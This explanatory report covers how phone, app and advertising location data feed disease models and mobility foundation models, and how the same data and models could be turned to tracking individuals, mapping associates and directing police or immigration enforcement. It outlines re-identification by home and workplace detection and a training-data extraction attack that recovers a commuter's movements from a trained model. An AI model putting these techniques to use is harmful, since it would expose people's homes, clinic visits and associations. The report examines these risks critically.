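# Dual-use risks of geospatial models trained on population movement and location data

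## Location data and the models trained on it

Location data are records of where people or their devices have been, and when. Phone operators, app developers and advertising firms collect them in very large quantities, mostly as a by-product of other business. Health agencies use the records to estimate how many people travel between districts, then use those estimates to forecast where an infection will spread and decide where to send staff or vaccines. Computer scientists also train machine-learning models on the records, including models that predict where a single person will go next. Police forces and security agencies have reasons to want both the records and the models, because a list of the places a phone has been usually shows where its owner sleeps and works, and often whom the owner meets.

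### Where the records come from

Call detail records are entries that phone operators keep for each call, text or data session, originally for billing. According to the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), a record usually contains a timestamp, a device code, codes for the calling and called parties, and the cell tower and antenna sector that handled the connection. Most towers have three sectors of 120 degrees each, so the record places a phone only within an area. BTS puts the accuracy at about 250 feet (75 metres) in cities and one to three miles in the countryside. The accuracy differs because of tower spacing, which is typically less than a few hundred metres in cities but may be several tens of kilometres in rural areas, according to Flowminder's *Introduction to mobile phone data*.

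A device leaves 50 to 180 such records a day, by BTS's count. Networks also exchange signals with phones that are on but idle, which yields a position every 15 to 60 minutes. Operators usually delete this signalling data after a short time and need separate equipment to keep it, according to *Design and Implementation of Mobile Phone Data Initiatives*, a United Nations manual (Riley, Rowe and colleagues, 2026). Any working phone produces records, so coverage is broad, but each operator has records only for its own customers, and children and the elderly are under-represented. American operators stopped sharing the data with analytics firms in 2018 over privacy and public-relations worries, but analysts still use it in Europe, Asia and South America.

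Smartphone apps supply much more precise positions, but their coverage is less steady. A phone calculates its latitude and longitude from satellite signals, usually to within some metres outdoors, and an app with permission sends them to its developer, who may pass them on to other firms. NCCID's *Insights for Public Health's Use of Mobility Data* (2023), a case study of a team at the Public Health Agency of Canada, notes that the sample changes daily or weekly with the number of app users, and that sellers do not reveal which apps the positions come from. StreetLight Data, an American traffic-analytics vendor, has said its sample covers roughly 12% of US adults, each identified by a code that stays the same for many weeks. The Canadian team found that app data and operator data showed similar rises and falls in general movement at national, provincial and health-region level, so the extra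 precision seems to have added little, at least for trends of that kind.

Advertising data come from the automated auctions that fill ad space in apps and on web pages. When a space opens, the app or page sends a bid request to an exchange, which forwards it to many possible buyers. The request can include a location and the phone's advertising identifier, a code that advertisers use to recognise a device. The location may come from satellite positioning or be only a guess based on the phone's internet address. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling*, by Lu, Feng and colleagues, rates such guesses as useful at the level of a city or region. The data cover people who use ad-funded apps and sites, at the moments when an ad loads. Any company that receives the request can keep a copy, so it is hard to know who holds the data. Data brokers, which buy or gather personal data for resale, deal in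 both location data from apps and advertising data.

Bluetooth proximity logs record who was near whom and need not include locations. Phones running a contact-tracing app broadcast changing codes and store the codes they receive, with signal strength as a rough measure of distance. The useful range is a few metres, and an encounter is recorded only if both people have the app. Some designs keep the log on the phone until its owner tests positive, while others store it on a health authority's server. *The Use of Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (Abu Awad, 2022) counts Bluetooth exchanges as mobility data.

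### One person's records in several forms

Suppose a woman named Mara lives in the Northside district of a fictional city, works in Centre and visits a clinic in Harbour on Tuesday evening. Over three days, her mobile operator keeps twelve call detail records. Tower N4 stands in Northside, C2 in Centre and H1 next to the clinic.

| Day | Time and tower |
|---|---|
| Monday | 07:10 N4; 09:05 C2; 17:40 C2; 21:30 N4 |
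| Tuesday | 07:25 N4; 09:10 C2; 18:15 H1; 22:05 N4 |
| Wednesday | 07:05 N4; 09:20 C2; 17:50 C2; 21:45 N4 |

The twelve entries form Mara's trajectory, a time-ordered list of the places one person or device has been. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) write it as *T* = (*l*₁, *l*₂, …, *l*ₙ), where *l*ᵢ is the person's location in the *i*-th time slot. Researchers usually simplify the raw positions before using them. In *Breaking Data Silos*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide a city into 500-metre squares and the day into half-hours, so Mara's clinic visit would become one square and one half-hour.

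The records become pseudonymous data when the operator replaces Mara's phone number with a code, say 7F3A. All twelve entries still carry that code, so analysts can still follow one person through them. One standard rule, given by BTS, takes the home to be where a device spends most nights between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the workplace to be where it spends most days between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Applied to 7F3A, the rule gives N4 as the home and C2 as the workplace, with no name needed. Operators do not always remove even this much identifying information. Lu and colleagues print a sample as an example of anonymous data, but it pairs the user code with the first seven digits of the phone number.

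Aggregated data are counts or averages over many people. One such count might be the 1,840 phones, including Mara's, that used towers in Harbour between 18:00 and 19:00 on Tuesday. Analysts often count by administrative district, though Flowminder's *Understanding CDR aggregates* describes counting by cluster of towers in cities that have enough towers. A flow table, also called an origin-destination matrix, is an aggregate that gives the number of people who went from each area to each other area in a period. Tuesday's table for the three districts might look like this:

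| From / to | Northside | Centre | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | – | 41,200 | 8,150 |
| Centre | 33,900 | – | 12,480 |
| Harbour | 14,700 | 9,020 | – |

Mara's trips add one to each of three cells in the table: Northside to Centre, Centre to Harbour, and Harbour to Northside. The table does not record that the same person made all three trips. It shows that 12,480 people went from Centre to Harbour, but not where any one of them slept that night.

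### Three kinds of model

The epidemic models that health agencies run on flow tables treat each district as a population with its own count of infected people, and use the table to move infection between districts. If *F*ᵢⱼ is the number of people travelling from district *i* to district *j*, and *p*ᵢ is the share of people in *i* who are infectious, the expected number of infectious arrivals in *j* is the sum of *F*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢ over all the other districts. With 0.5% of people infectious in Centre and 0.1% in Northside, Tuesday's table implies about 62 infectious arrivals in Harbour from Centre and 8 from Northside. This assumes that travellers are as likely to be infectious as people in their district who stay at home. The model forecasts cases by district from flows and case counts, without using any individual's movements.

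A place-embedding model combines many kinds of information about an area into a list of numbers that summarises the area and the people in it as a group. Other researchers use these numbers to predict things such as income or disease rates. *MoRA*, a model presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, produces 128 numbers per place. Its developers started with a billion-link network of movements between places, then trained the model to align satellite images, population statistics and more than 100 million points of interest (such as shops, schools and clinics) with this network. MoRA outperformed earlier models by an average of 12.9% across nine prediction tasks. Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model is another place-embedding model.

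Mobility prediction models differ from both in that they work on individuals. The input is one person's recent locations, and the output is a probability for each place that person might go next. Meng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *MoveFM-R*, give the usual formula, in which the probability of a whole trajectory *S* is a product of single steps:

*P*(*S*) = ∏ᵢ *P*(*l*ᵢ | *l*₁, …, *l*ᵢ₋₁; *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ)

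Each factor is the probability of the next place *l*ᵢ given all earlier places and the times *t* up to and including the current step. Training adjusts the model to make the trajectories in the data as probable as possible. Language models learn to predict the next word in the same way, and much of the recent work applies their methods to places.

### From Markov chains to foundation models

Most early prediction models were Markov chains, which predict the next place from the current one alone, based on how often each move occurred in the past. Mara left Centre three times, twice for Northside and once for Harbour, so a chain built on her records gives Northside a probability of two thirds and Harbour one third, whatever the day of the week. With months of data, a person would notice that her Harbour trips fall on Tuesdays, but the simple chain cannot store that pattern. Recurrent neural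 networks can capture it because they carry a running summary of the sequence so far. DeepMove, published in 2018, added an attention mechanism, which weighs earlier parts of the history by their relevance to the present step and so picks up daily and weekly habits.

All of these models needed fresh training for each city. Developers instead train a foundation model once on a large, general collection of traces, then adapt it to a new city or task with little extra data. For *UniTraj*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2024) assembled 2.45 million trajectories and 8.8 billion raw GPS points from 70 countries, and trained their model by hiding parts of each trajectory and having it fill the gaps. *Towards a Trajectory-powered Foundation Model of Mobility* (Kuznetsov, Choudhury and Kreidieh, 2024), a position paper from Google, called for a general model of this kind to serve transport, city planning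 and tourism.

Han, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TrajMoE*, provide the most direct measure of what the newer methods add, because they tested old and new models on the same 200,000 trajectories from each of six American cities. A Markov chain's first guess was right in 10% to 20% of cases, depending on the city, and DeepMove's in 15% to 28%. Their own model, trained on five cities and then briefly on the sixth, reached 24% to 36%. More training data consistently improved accuracy. In Los Angeles, accuracy rose from 11% to 24% as the general training set grew from 50,000 to a million trajectories, with no sign of levelling off. They also report that 5% of a new city's data is enough to match a model trained from scratch on all of it. Their figures support this for Atlanta, Seattle and Washington and very nearly for New York, but not for Chicago or Los Angeles. A later version of the model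 is called MoveGPT.

Kouam and colleagues cite accuracies above 80% or 90% from other studies. These figures are hard to compare because they depend on the size of the map squares and on whether they include correct predictions that a person will stay put.

Several current models do more than predict the next place a person will visit. Meng and colleagues combined a mobility model with a language model, so that a user can describe an event in words, such as a road accident, and get a trajectory changed to reflect it. In *TraXion*, Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues (2026) built a model that keeps a separate list of numbers for each person in the dataset, and trained it to tell that person's visits from everyone else's. After one round of general training on each dataset, they adapted the model to predict next visits, flag visits that are unusual for a person, and infer which people know each other.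 The same method worked on company login records and intensive-care data.

Building a basic model of this kind takes no rare skill. *Building a Foundation Model for Trajectory from Scratch* (Merten, Sakr and Dejaegere, 2025), a tutorial with open code, starts from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released publicly. It replaces the model's word inputs with latitude, longitude and time, has it predict the change in position from one step to the next, and cuts it down to two layers. Good data are much harder to get. The UniTraj traces are car and other motorised trips that volunteers uploaded to OpenStreetMap, a free online map, and they last six minutes on average, so they reveal little about anyone's daily life. Yuan and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that the era of large foundation models had not yet arrived for human mobility, chiefly because institutions cannot freely share trajectories,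 and researchers who want real ones typically have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Phone operators, and health agencies that have persuaded an operator to help, have the data that most of these researchers lack.

### Dual use, and the example of a health agency

Dual use is a term from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military uses. Applied to location data, it means that the same records or model can serve both public health and the surveillance of individuals. Repurposing means using data or a model for something other than its original purpose. The health uses of call records are already repurposing, since phone operators kept those records for billing. The term is neutral, and the dispute is over which new purposes are acceptable and who may decide.

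Suppose a health agency receives pseudonymous records of one million phone subscribers, including Mara, during an outbreak. Its analysts build a daily table of flows between districts and feed it into an epidemic model. They also train a mobility prediction model on the trajectories to estimate how people will move if the city closes a station or a market. Some months later, police investigating a fire that broke out in Harbour that Tuesday evening ask the agency for help.

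Police officers might ask for the records. They could then list every code that appeared at H1 around the time of the fire, follow 7F3A back to N4 at night, and ask the operator for the name. This reuse of the data would put Mara under suspicion because she went to a clinic.

Officers might instead ask to reuse the outputs of the agency's tables and models. The flow table would show how many people usually travel to Harbour on a Tuesday, but it would not identify anyone. However, if officers already have a suspect's recent locations from another source, they can enter them into the prediction model and get back the places where the suspect will probably go next. This works even if the suspect is not one of the million subscribers, because the model applies patterns found in other people's movements.

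Training data extraction is a separate risk, in which someone uses a trained model to recover details of the records it was trained on. Kouam and colleagues describe an attacker who knows where a commuter works and enters that location into the model. The model continues the sequence with the places where the commuter really goes after work, possibly a home address or a medical clinic. The attack depends on memorisation, which means that the model has retained details of particular training records. It can expose only people whose records were in the training data, as Mara's were.

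If the agency had deleted the records when the outbreak ended, the police could no longer get them from the agency, but they could still run the model or try to extract Mara's movements from it. The operator may also still have the original records, under her phone number.

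## How population-movement models are used in disease control

Studies cited by Lu and colleagues found that movement predicted the spread of epidemics better than web searches, population size or a city's economic output, and that distance from the source of an outbreak was of limited use. Many models still leave movement out. *High-performance metapopulation models for epidemic emergencies* (Zunker, Gerstein and Kühn, 2026) cites a review of 37 models of Covid-19 in Belgium, only three of which divided the country into areas.

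### An epidemic model with several districts

The usual epidemic model sorts the people of a district into four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered. If nobody travels, each susceptible person's daily risk of infection is *β* × *I*/*N*, where *I*/*N* is the share of people in the district who are infectious. *β* is the number of contacts a person has in a day multiplied by the chance that contact with an infectious person passes on the disease.

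Zunker and colleagues extend this to many districts by splitting the day in two. Everyone spends the first part in their home district, and some people spend the second part elsewhere. For a single age group, the daily risk to a resident of district *i* is

*λ*ᵢ = *β* [ *θ* × *I*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ + (1 − *θ*) × ∑ⱼ *m*ᵢⱼ × *I*′ⱼ/*N*′ⱼ ]

The first term covers the share *θ* of the day that people spend at home. In the second term, *m*ᵢⱼ is the share of district *i*'s residents who are in district *j* during the rest of the day, and *I*′ⱼ/*N*′ⱼ is the infectious share of everyone present in *j* at that time, wherever they live. Infection can therefore reach a district when residents catch it while they are away or when visitors bring it in.

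Suppose Northside, Centre and Harbour each have 10,000 residents, and Harbour has no cases yet. The table shows where the residents of each district spend the second half of the day.

| Residents of | Infectious residents | In Northside | In Centre | In Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 20 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Centre | 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Harbour | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
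| Everyone present | | 8,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Infectious people present | | 24 | 84 | 12 |

The infectious share by day is 84/12,000, or 0.7%, in Centre and 12/10,000, or 0.12%, in Harbour. A fifth of Harbour's residents spend the day in Centre and four fifths stay in Harbour, so the average infectious share around them is 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.12% = 0.236%. With *θ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.5, their daily risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.236%, or 0.059%. The model therefore predicts 5.9 new infections among Harbour's residents on the first day, about 3.5 caught in Centre and 2.4 caught in Harbour from visitors.

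The model adds the 5.9 new infections to Harbour's exposed group, moves some exposed people to the infectious group and some infectious people to the recovered group, and repeats the calculation for the next day. An agency can test a policy by changing the table. For example, if travel between all three districts halves, the first day's infections in Harbour fall from 5.9 to 3.4.

The calculation assumes that people within a district mix evenly. Modellers can allow for sick people travelling less by using separate travel shares for each age group or stage of illness. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Zunker and colleagues simulated a worldwide outbreak across 12,865 areas in 24 seconds on graphics processors. They also compared this formula with a more elaborate version that counts travellers from each home district separately. The two versions produced similar epidemics in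 a test with four districts, but the difference grew as the cycle of departure and return became longer.

### Where the travel figures come from

Travel figures can come from phone records or from several other sources. The Global Epidemic and Mobility model, which Lu and colleagues describe, combines airline traffic with commuting statistics. A model of the 2010 cholera outbreak in Haiti estimated travel from the population of each area and the distances between areas. This method is useful where nobody has measured travel, but it cannot reflect a sudden change such as a lockdown. To capture such changes, researchers in Germany used weekly averages of daily trips between counties, and found that movement fell considerably early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

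Some forecasters combine an epidemic model with a neural network. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge-enhanced Spatio-temporal Epidemic Forecasting*, feed recent daily cases and daily flows between regions into a network that estimates how fast the disease will spread in each region. A multi-region epidemic model then uses these estimates to forecast cases up to 14 days ahead. In tests on Covid-19 in Japan's 47 prefectures and on influenza, the combined system's forecast error was on average 11.1% lower than the best competing model's. A provincial disease-control centre in China now uses the system. Earlier models had already used flows between regions, so the 11.1% reflects a better method and is weak evidence of how much the movement data contribute.

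### Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model

Researchers add place embeddings from Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM) to their own disease models. PDFM itself has no equation for infection and no table of movement between places.

Agarwal, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model*, built the first version for postal codes and counties in the United States. For each area they collected:

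- how often people made each of 1,000 common web searches
- how many places Google Maps lists in each of 1,192 categories, such as pharmacies
- how busy each category of place was over a month
- weather and air quality.

Busyness is the only input that comes directly from people's movements. It reflects the number of visits to each category of place, but not where the visitors came from. Agarwal and colleagues say they would like to add flows between postal codes.

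A neural network compresses these inputs, more than 3,000 values per area, into 330 numbers and then tries to rebuild the inputs from them. It rebuilds the search data from the first 128 numbers, the map and busyness data from the next 128, and the weather and air quality data from the last 74. Training, which requires no health data at this stage, reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt values, so the 330 numbers come to hold whatever best distinguishes one area from another.

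The 2024 version was a graph neural network, in which each area's embedding also drew on areas within 100 miles and on areas with similar searches. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a version that encodes each place separately, replaces search phrases with broader topics, and uses data on how busy 683 categories of place are.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the 2024 version on 27 tasks, 21 of them about health, such as estimating the diabetes rate in a postal code. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation between places that the predictions account for. A perfect score is 1, and guessing the average everywhere scores 0. When they hid a fifth of counties and predicted the missing values (interpolation), they reported a mean R² of 0.83, but that figure counts the 21 health tasks as one. The plain average over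 all 27 tasks is 0.75, and the health average is 0.73. When they hid whole states, the health average fell to 0.58.

On the health tasks, the search part of the embedding scored 0.65 by itself and the maps and busyness part scored 0.64, so much of the information in the two overlaps. The values treated as true in these tasks were estimates that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had modelled from survey and census data, so a high score partly means that PDFM can reproduce another model's results.

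By October 2025, Google had extended the embeddings to 17 countries and produced a new set for each month (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025, *Earth AI*).

### Four tests on public-health problems

Muslim and colleagues report four case studies of whole populations and a fifth on postpartum depression in individual women. In each, researchers compared predictions made with and without PDFM embeddings, except in the vaccination study, where they compared predictions made with and without a neighbouring country's embeddings. Hospital and university researchers led the vaccination and heart-disease studies, and Google staff helped lead the other two population studies.

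In the vaccination study, researchers tested whether information about nearby parts of Canada helps predict measles, mumps and rubella vaccination in American counties. They started with a model that used only each county's own embedding, then added the embeddings of Canadian postal areas within 150 km, giving the nearest areas the most weight. In the 146 counties near the border, R² rose from 0.159 to 0.216. The improvement disappeared when they assigned the Canadian data to border counties at random, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

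The practical gain is modest. The typical error fell from 7.0 to 6.8 percentage points, and the better model still leaves almost four fifths of the variation unexplained. Muslim and colleagues attribute the gain to habits and attitudes shared across the border. Their data are consistent with this, but the Canadian embeddings also describe buildings, weather and air quality, and the study did not separate the effects of these from those of behaviour.

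Final counts of heart disease deaths in American counties arrive one to two years late. The researchers tested whether PDFM could help estimate the 2023 deaths in 3,091 counties, and compared it with ten census measures such as age, income and unemployment. Given ten years of earlier deaths for every county, a decision-tree model missed the true count by 26.2 deaths on average. Adding census data cut this error to 19.1 and adding PDFM cut it to 18.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. In a second type of model, which already accounted for trends over time and similarities between neighbouring counties, neither source helped by itself.

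They also estimated deaths in counties with no earlier records. In the better of two models, census data reduced the average error from 48.4 to 42.1 deaths. PDFM reduced it only to 45.0, which was not a significant improvement. PDFM's main advantage here is speed, because an embedding needs one month of data, while the census measures pool five years of surveys and take up to another year to be published.

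The dengue study covered about 2,450 Mexican municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. The starting model already used past cases, temperature and rainfall. Adding PDFM improved its forecasts on average one month ahead but gave no reliable improvement at three or six months. Even at one month, forecasts improved in only 48% of municipalities, but the gains there were larger than the losses elsewhere. The gains were concentrated in places where dengue was spreading. The researchers identified those places from the cases that later occurred, so an agency would not know in advance exactly which forecasts to trust.

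By contrast, Bell and colleagues report that in an earlier test on dengue in Brazil, PDFM helped most at medium and long range, raising one model's R² from 0.456 to 0.656 at 12 months. That work was still in preparation, and their short summary gives no reason for the difference from the results in Mexico.

The cholera study, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has the clearest practical use. Each week, a model ranked up to 403 health zones by the risk of a new outbreak, defined as at least 100 suspected cases within three weeks. The researchers trained it on records up to October 2023 and tested it on the following 89 weeks. Response teams work from short lists, so the researchers counted how many of the top five zones then had an outbreak. In forecasts eight weeks ahead, adding PDFM raised the average from 1.78 zones to 2.10. It also produced a significant gain at four weeks, but not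 at one or two weeks, when recent case counts were already a good guide.

Muslim and colleagues describe the gains at both four and eight weeks as significant on a broader measure of accuracy that covers all the zones. Their table supports this only for four weeks. At eight weeks, the p-value after correction for the number of tests is 0.064, above the usual limit of 0.05.

These results support the limited claim that PDFM can improve some forecasts, mostly those one to two months ahead, and can stand in for outdated census data. They do not show how much of the gain comes from movement, because none of the four studies tested the busyness data separately from the search, map and weather data. The studies also measured prediction accuracy, not infections prevented or lives saved.

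### Bias from uneven phone and internet use

Phone data under-represent children, the elderly, and residents of poor, badly connected regions. Lu and colleagues note that travel surveys can include these people.

The three-district example shows how this can distort a forecast. Suppose the table came from phone records, but only half of Harbour's residents have phones. Suppose also that 20% of phone owners go to Centre by day, compared with 5% of the other residents. The true share of residents who go to Centre is then 12.5% rather than 20%, and the expected number of new infections in Harbour is 4.8 rather than 5.9. The agency would overestimate Harbour's risk by almost a quarter. If people without phones travelled more than phone owners, perhaps to find casual work, it would underestimate the risk.

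A larger sample of phones would not correct this error, because the added phones would belong to the same kind of people. An agency needs outside information, such as a household survey, to learn how the people missing from the phone data travel.

PDFM has a similar weakness. Only 19.7% of people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo used the internet in 2024, and searches were so sparse that the researchers had to pool six months of them. They also had too few areas to train the usual neural network, so they used a simpler statistical method to compress the data to 200 numbers. When Bell and colleagues used the embeddings to predict elevation, night-time lights, population density and tree cover, they obtained a mean R² of 0.63 in Nigeria, compared with 0.92 in the United States. Low internet use may explain part of the gap, though the comparison does not isolate its effect. Some of the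 countries with the most to gain from such a model, because their health statistics are weak, also have the least data to put into it.

### The detail each use requires

The level of detail in the data matters for privacy as well as accuracy, since an agency has no need to collect detail its model does not use. The table lists the level of detail researchers used in each case, though coarser data might also have worked.

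| Use | Area | Period | Individual trajectories in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model with several districts | District | One table of where residents spend the day | No |
| Covid-19 forecasts in Japan | Prefecture | Daily flows | No |
| Tracking travel in Germany during lockdown | County | Weekly average of daily trips | No |
| Vaccination near the US-Canada border | US county and Canadian postal area | One month | No |
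| Heart-disease deaths | US county | One month | No |
| Dengue forecasts | Municipality | One month | No |
| Cholera forecasts | Health zone | Six months for searches | No |
| Agent-based simulation | Individual | Movements through the day | Usually |

Although the embeddings are updated monthly, recent data made little difference in the dengue study. Embeddings from October 2023 and October 2025 gave almost the same improvement, so they mostly captured lasting features of a place. Recent data may matter more for respiratory infections. Bell and colleagues estimated the share of emergency visits due to Covid-19, influenza and another common virus, RSV, and made smaller errors in several seasons when they used each month's own embedding instead of one from July 2023. They calculated their margins of error as if neighbouring counties and successive months were independent, which probably makes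 the advantage look more certain than it is.

For every use in the table except the last, a health agency could work from counts for whole areas, but someone still has to process individual records to produce those counts. The district model, for example, uses data on where residents spend the day, so a phone operator would first have to assign each phone a home district. The operator could do this on its own systems and send the agency only the resulting counts.

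Agent-based simulations represent each person separately, with a daily routine and a chance of infection at every meeting. Lu and colleagues write that these simulations typically draw on individual movement data, such as satellite positioning data. A summary can sometimes replace the individual records. In one study that they describe, Machens and colleagues started from detailed logs of who had been near whom, sorted people into groups, and kept only the distribution of contact times between each pair of groups. A network built from this summary had about as many contacts as the original, with a similar mix of long and short ones.

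The case for individual data is strongest when a policy concerns a single site. A district model can estimate what happens if travel between Northside and Centre halves, but it cannot estimate the effect of closing one market in Centre, because the table contains no information about who goes to that market or where they would go instead.

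## How the same models can be used to monitor people

Each output in the table below has a health use and a monitoring use. The last column lists what an agency would have to add to go from the health use to the monitoring use.

| Output | Health use | Monitoring use | What monitoring also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home and workplace of each device | Assigning residents to districts in an epidemic model | Finding where a person lives or works | Results for single devices, and a link from a device to a name |
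| Co-location (devices in the same place at the same time) | Tracing the contacts of an infected person | Mapping a person's associates | Names, and records that cover a long period |
| Next-location prediction | Estimating where people will go if a market closes | Anticipating where one person will be | That person's recent locations |
| Unusual crowding | Finding events where infection may spread | Noticing a protest or religious meeting | Knowledge of what the event is, and individual records to learn who attended |
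| Area risk scores | Choosing where to send vaccines or treatment kits | Choosing where to send patrols or immigration officers | Past figures for whatever the agency wants to predict, such as arrests |

### Monitoring individuals

To count the residents of each district for an epidemic model, a phone operator first assigns each phone a home tower. Mara's location record pairs her code, 7F3A, with tower N4. The health agency needs only the district count, but an investigator would want Mara's record. Home detection is routine enough that researchers have published free software for it. *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"* (2025), a study of Americans' comfort with such inferences, cites that software. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Location Data in the Context of Public Health, Research, and Law Enforcement* (2022), Rebecca Williams of the American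 Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained that home detection works because people do not go to random homes and workplaces. A tower covers many homes, however, so police would still need the operator's customer records or more precise app data to identify Mara as 7F3A.

Contact tracers and investigators both want a list of the devices that were near one person's device. A contact tracer includes strangers on a bus because they can catch the disease too, but an investigator looking for the person's associates has to exclude them. Being in the same area for one hour is poor evidence that two people know each other. In the earlier example, 1,840 phones used the Harbour towers in the same hour as Mara's. Repeated meetings are better evidence, so investigators need a longer record than contact tracers do.

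A phone or SIM card does not always correspond to one person. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) points out that several people in a poor community may share one phone, while someone in an area with bad reception may own several SIM cards. An analyst could therefore mistake one person with several SIM cards for a network of political dissidents.

Next-location prediction is less reliable for following one person than for planning. A health agency adds up predictions for thousands of people, so some of the errors cancel out, but someone following one person depends on predictions about that person alone. The top prediction from the best model that Han and colleagues tested was correct in 24% to 36% of cases. At 30%, the chance of three correct predictions in a row would be 0.3³, or under 3%, if each were independent. Accuracy probably varies widely around the average,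 because a commuter's return home is much easier to predict than a first visit to a clinic.

### Monitoring groups

An agency can detect a gathering from counts alone. Suppose the Harbour cell towers handle an average of 1,800 phones between 18:00 and 19:00 on a Tuesday, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 60. A count of 1,840 would be unremarkable, at only 0.7 standard deviations above average. A count of 2,400 would be ten standard deviations above average, which even a crude alarm could detect.

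A count of people at a location would look the same for a concert, a protest or a queue for vaccines. That may not matter to a health agency, because people can infect each other at any of them. Police would need another source to learn what the event was, and individual records to learn who was there.

Area risk scores are easier to redirect. A police force could train a model like the cholera one that Muslim and colleagues describe, using crime records instead of case counts, and use the ranking of areas to decide where to patrol. It could also try adding embeddings from Google's PDFM. PDFM's inputs include symptom searches and clinic visits, but it is not trained to target any particular disease, and Bell and colleagues report that it has been useful in retail as well as public health. The first release, which covers American postal codes, is publicly available. Researchers already use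 movement data to study disease and crime. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) cites work on malaria and on urban crime, and the 2025 study of Americans' attitudes cites an attempt to improve short-term crime forecasts with mobility flows.

### How a map with no personal data can direct enforcement

Publishers of movement data usually remove small counts to protect individuals. Facebook did this with the flows used in *Risk mapping for COVID-19 outbreaks in Australia using mobility data* (2020), dropping any route with fewer than 10 users in an eight-hour period. The rule hides a lone traveller between two villages, but it keeps detailed data on crowded urban areas, which would include a busy immigrant neighbourhood.

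Analysts can then add information about who uses each place. *The tradeoff between the utility and risk of location data* (2019) describes the Atlas of Inequality, an MIT project to measure segregation in Boston. Researchers combined aggregate location data with census areas to show which income groups visit which shops and restaurants. With census figures on country of birth, the same method could show where immigrants are likely to spend their time.

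Suppose such a map leads immigration officers to Northside, where 12% of residents have no right to remain in the country, compared with 3% across the city. Officers who stop residents at random in Northside will find four times as many people without that right as they would with the same number of random stops across the city. However, 88 of every 100 residents they stop will be in the country lawfully. The map contains no information about any of them individually, and a resident who has never owned a phone is as likely to be stopped as Mara.

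If the agency trains its model on its own enforcement records, the map's predictions can also reinforce themselves. For example, two neighbourhoods might each have 100 offences a month, of which police normally record 10. If the agency uses the map to send twice as many patrols to one of them, and officers there record 20 offences, the next version of the model will rate that neighbourhood twice as dangerous, though the number of offences there hasn't changed. Disease counts have a similar weakness, since more testing finds more cases, but a health agency can correct for the number of tests.

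The US Department of Homeland Security is funding a system that collects emergency-call data and produces heat maps to predict incidents, according to *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*. Officers could use these maps in the same way as maps based on movement data.

Asgarinia's *Big Data as Tracking Technology and Problems of the Group* (2023) cites figures from New York City, where Black or Latino people made up 92% of those arrested for breaking Covid-19 rules. The figures suggest that a map of infection risk would have gone to a police force that was already enforcing health rules unevenly, but they do not show that a model or map sent officers to particular neighbourhoods.

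### The literature on group privacy

Data-protection law mainly protects identifiable people, so it deals poorly with harm to groups. In her chapter of *Group Privacy*, Taylor argues that large-scale data analysis may conceal individuals within a group but cannot conceal the group itself. An agency that does not identify individuals has no duty to inform anyone, and it is almost impossible to find out whether misuse affected a particular person. European law at the time also exempted many of the likely purposes, including research, national security and public safety. Taylor's cases, which include disease tracking in poorer countries, concern potential harm because the uses were still being developed.

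The groups being monitored often exist only in the analysis. A city project in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, used lights, colours and scents to influence the behaviour of people in certain nightlife areas. They were a group only because they were in the same place at the same time. Helm's literature review, *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, also treats people's ignorance of such groupings as a central problem.

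Asgarinia uses a distinction from the philosopher Anton Vedder to explain why judging people this way is unfair. A property is distributive if every member of the group has it, and non-distributive if it is true only of the group as a whole, like an average. Northside's 12% is non-distributive. An officer who treats each resident as a suspect because of that figure is applying a fact about the group to individuals, most of whom do not fit it.

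Scholars disagree about the remedy. Vedder would extend each person's privacy rights to cover information that others attribute to them as members of a group. Luciano Floridi argues that the group itself should hold a right to privacy, separate from its members' rights. Asgarinia gives two reasons why individual rights are not enough. Everyone in the training data may have consented, while the harm falls on people who were never in it. Members of a group may also want different things, so the group's interest is not simply the sum of theirs.

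Asgarinia also sees the main difficulty with Floridi's proposal. A company can hold rights because its identity survives changes of staff, and members of a community can hold rights jointly because they act together, but neither condition applies to the residents of a square on a risk map. Asgarinia still supports a group right on practical grounds, for example where releasing health information about a group would damage its members' relations with other people, but this leaves open who could bring a complaint.

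Another approach, from Bart van der Sloot, treats group privacy as a duty on the state not to use its power arbitrarily, for instance by discriminating between groups without good reason. This looks more workable for police maps, since a court could compare how an agency treats two neighbourhoods without deciding exactly who belongs to each group. But the duty overlaps heavily with existing rules against discrimination, so it is less clear what a separate right to privacy would add.

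### How much place embeddings reveal about individuals

In a case study of postpartum depression, Muslim and colleagues tested how much a place embedding helps with predictions about individuals. Their data were survey answers from 332,970 American women who gave birth between 2012 and 2021. They first used each mother's state, education, smoking, weight before pregnancy and marital status to predict whether she had depressive symptoms. They then replaced the state with a PDFM embedding.

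They scored both models by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen mother with symptoms a higher risk than a randomly chosen mother without them. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The first model scored 0.62, and adding the embedding raised this by 0.0020, which means it ranked about two more of every 1,000 such pairs correctly.

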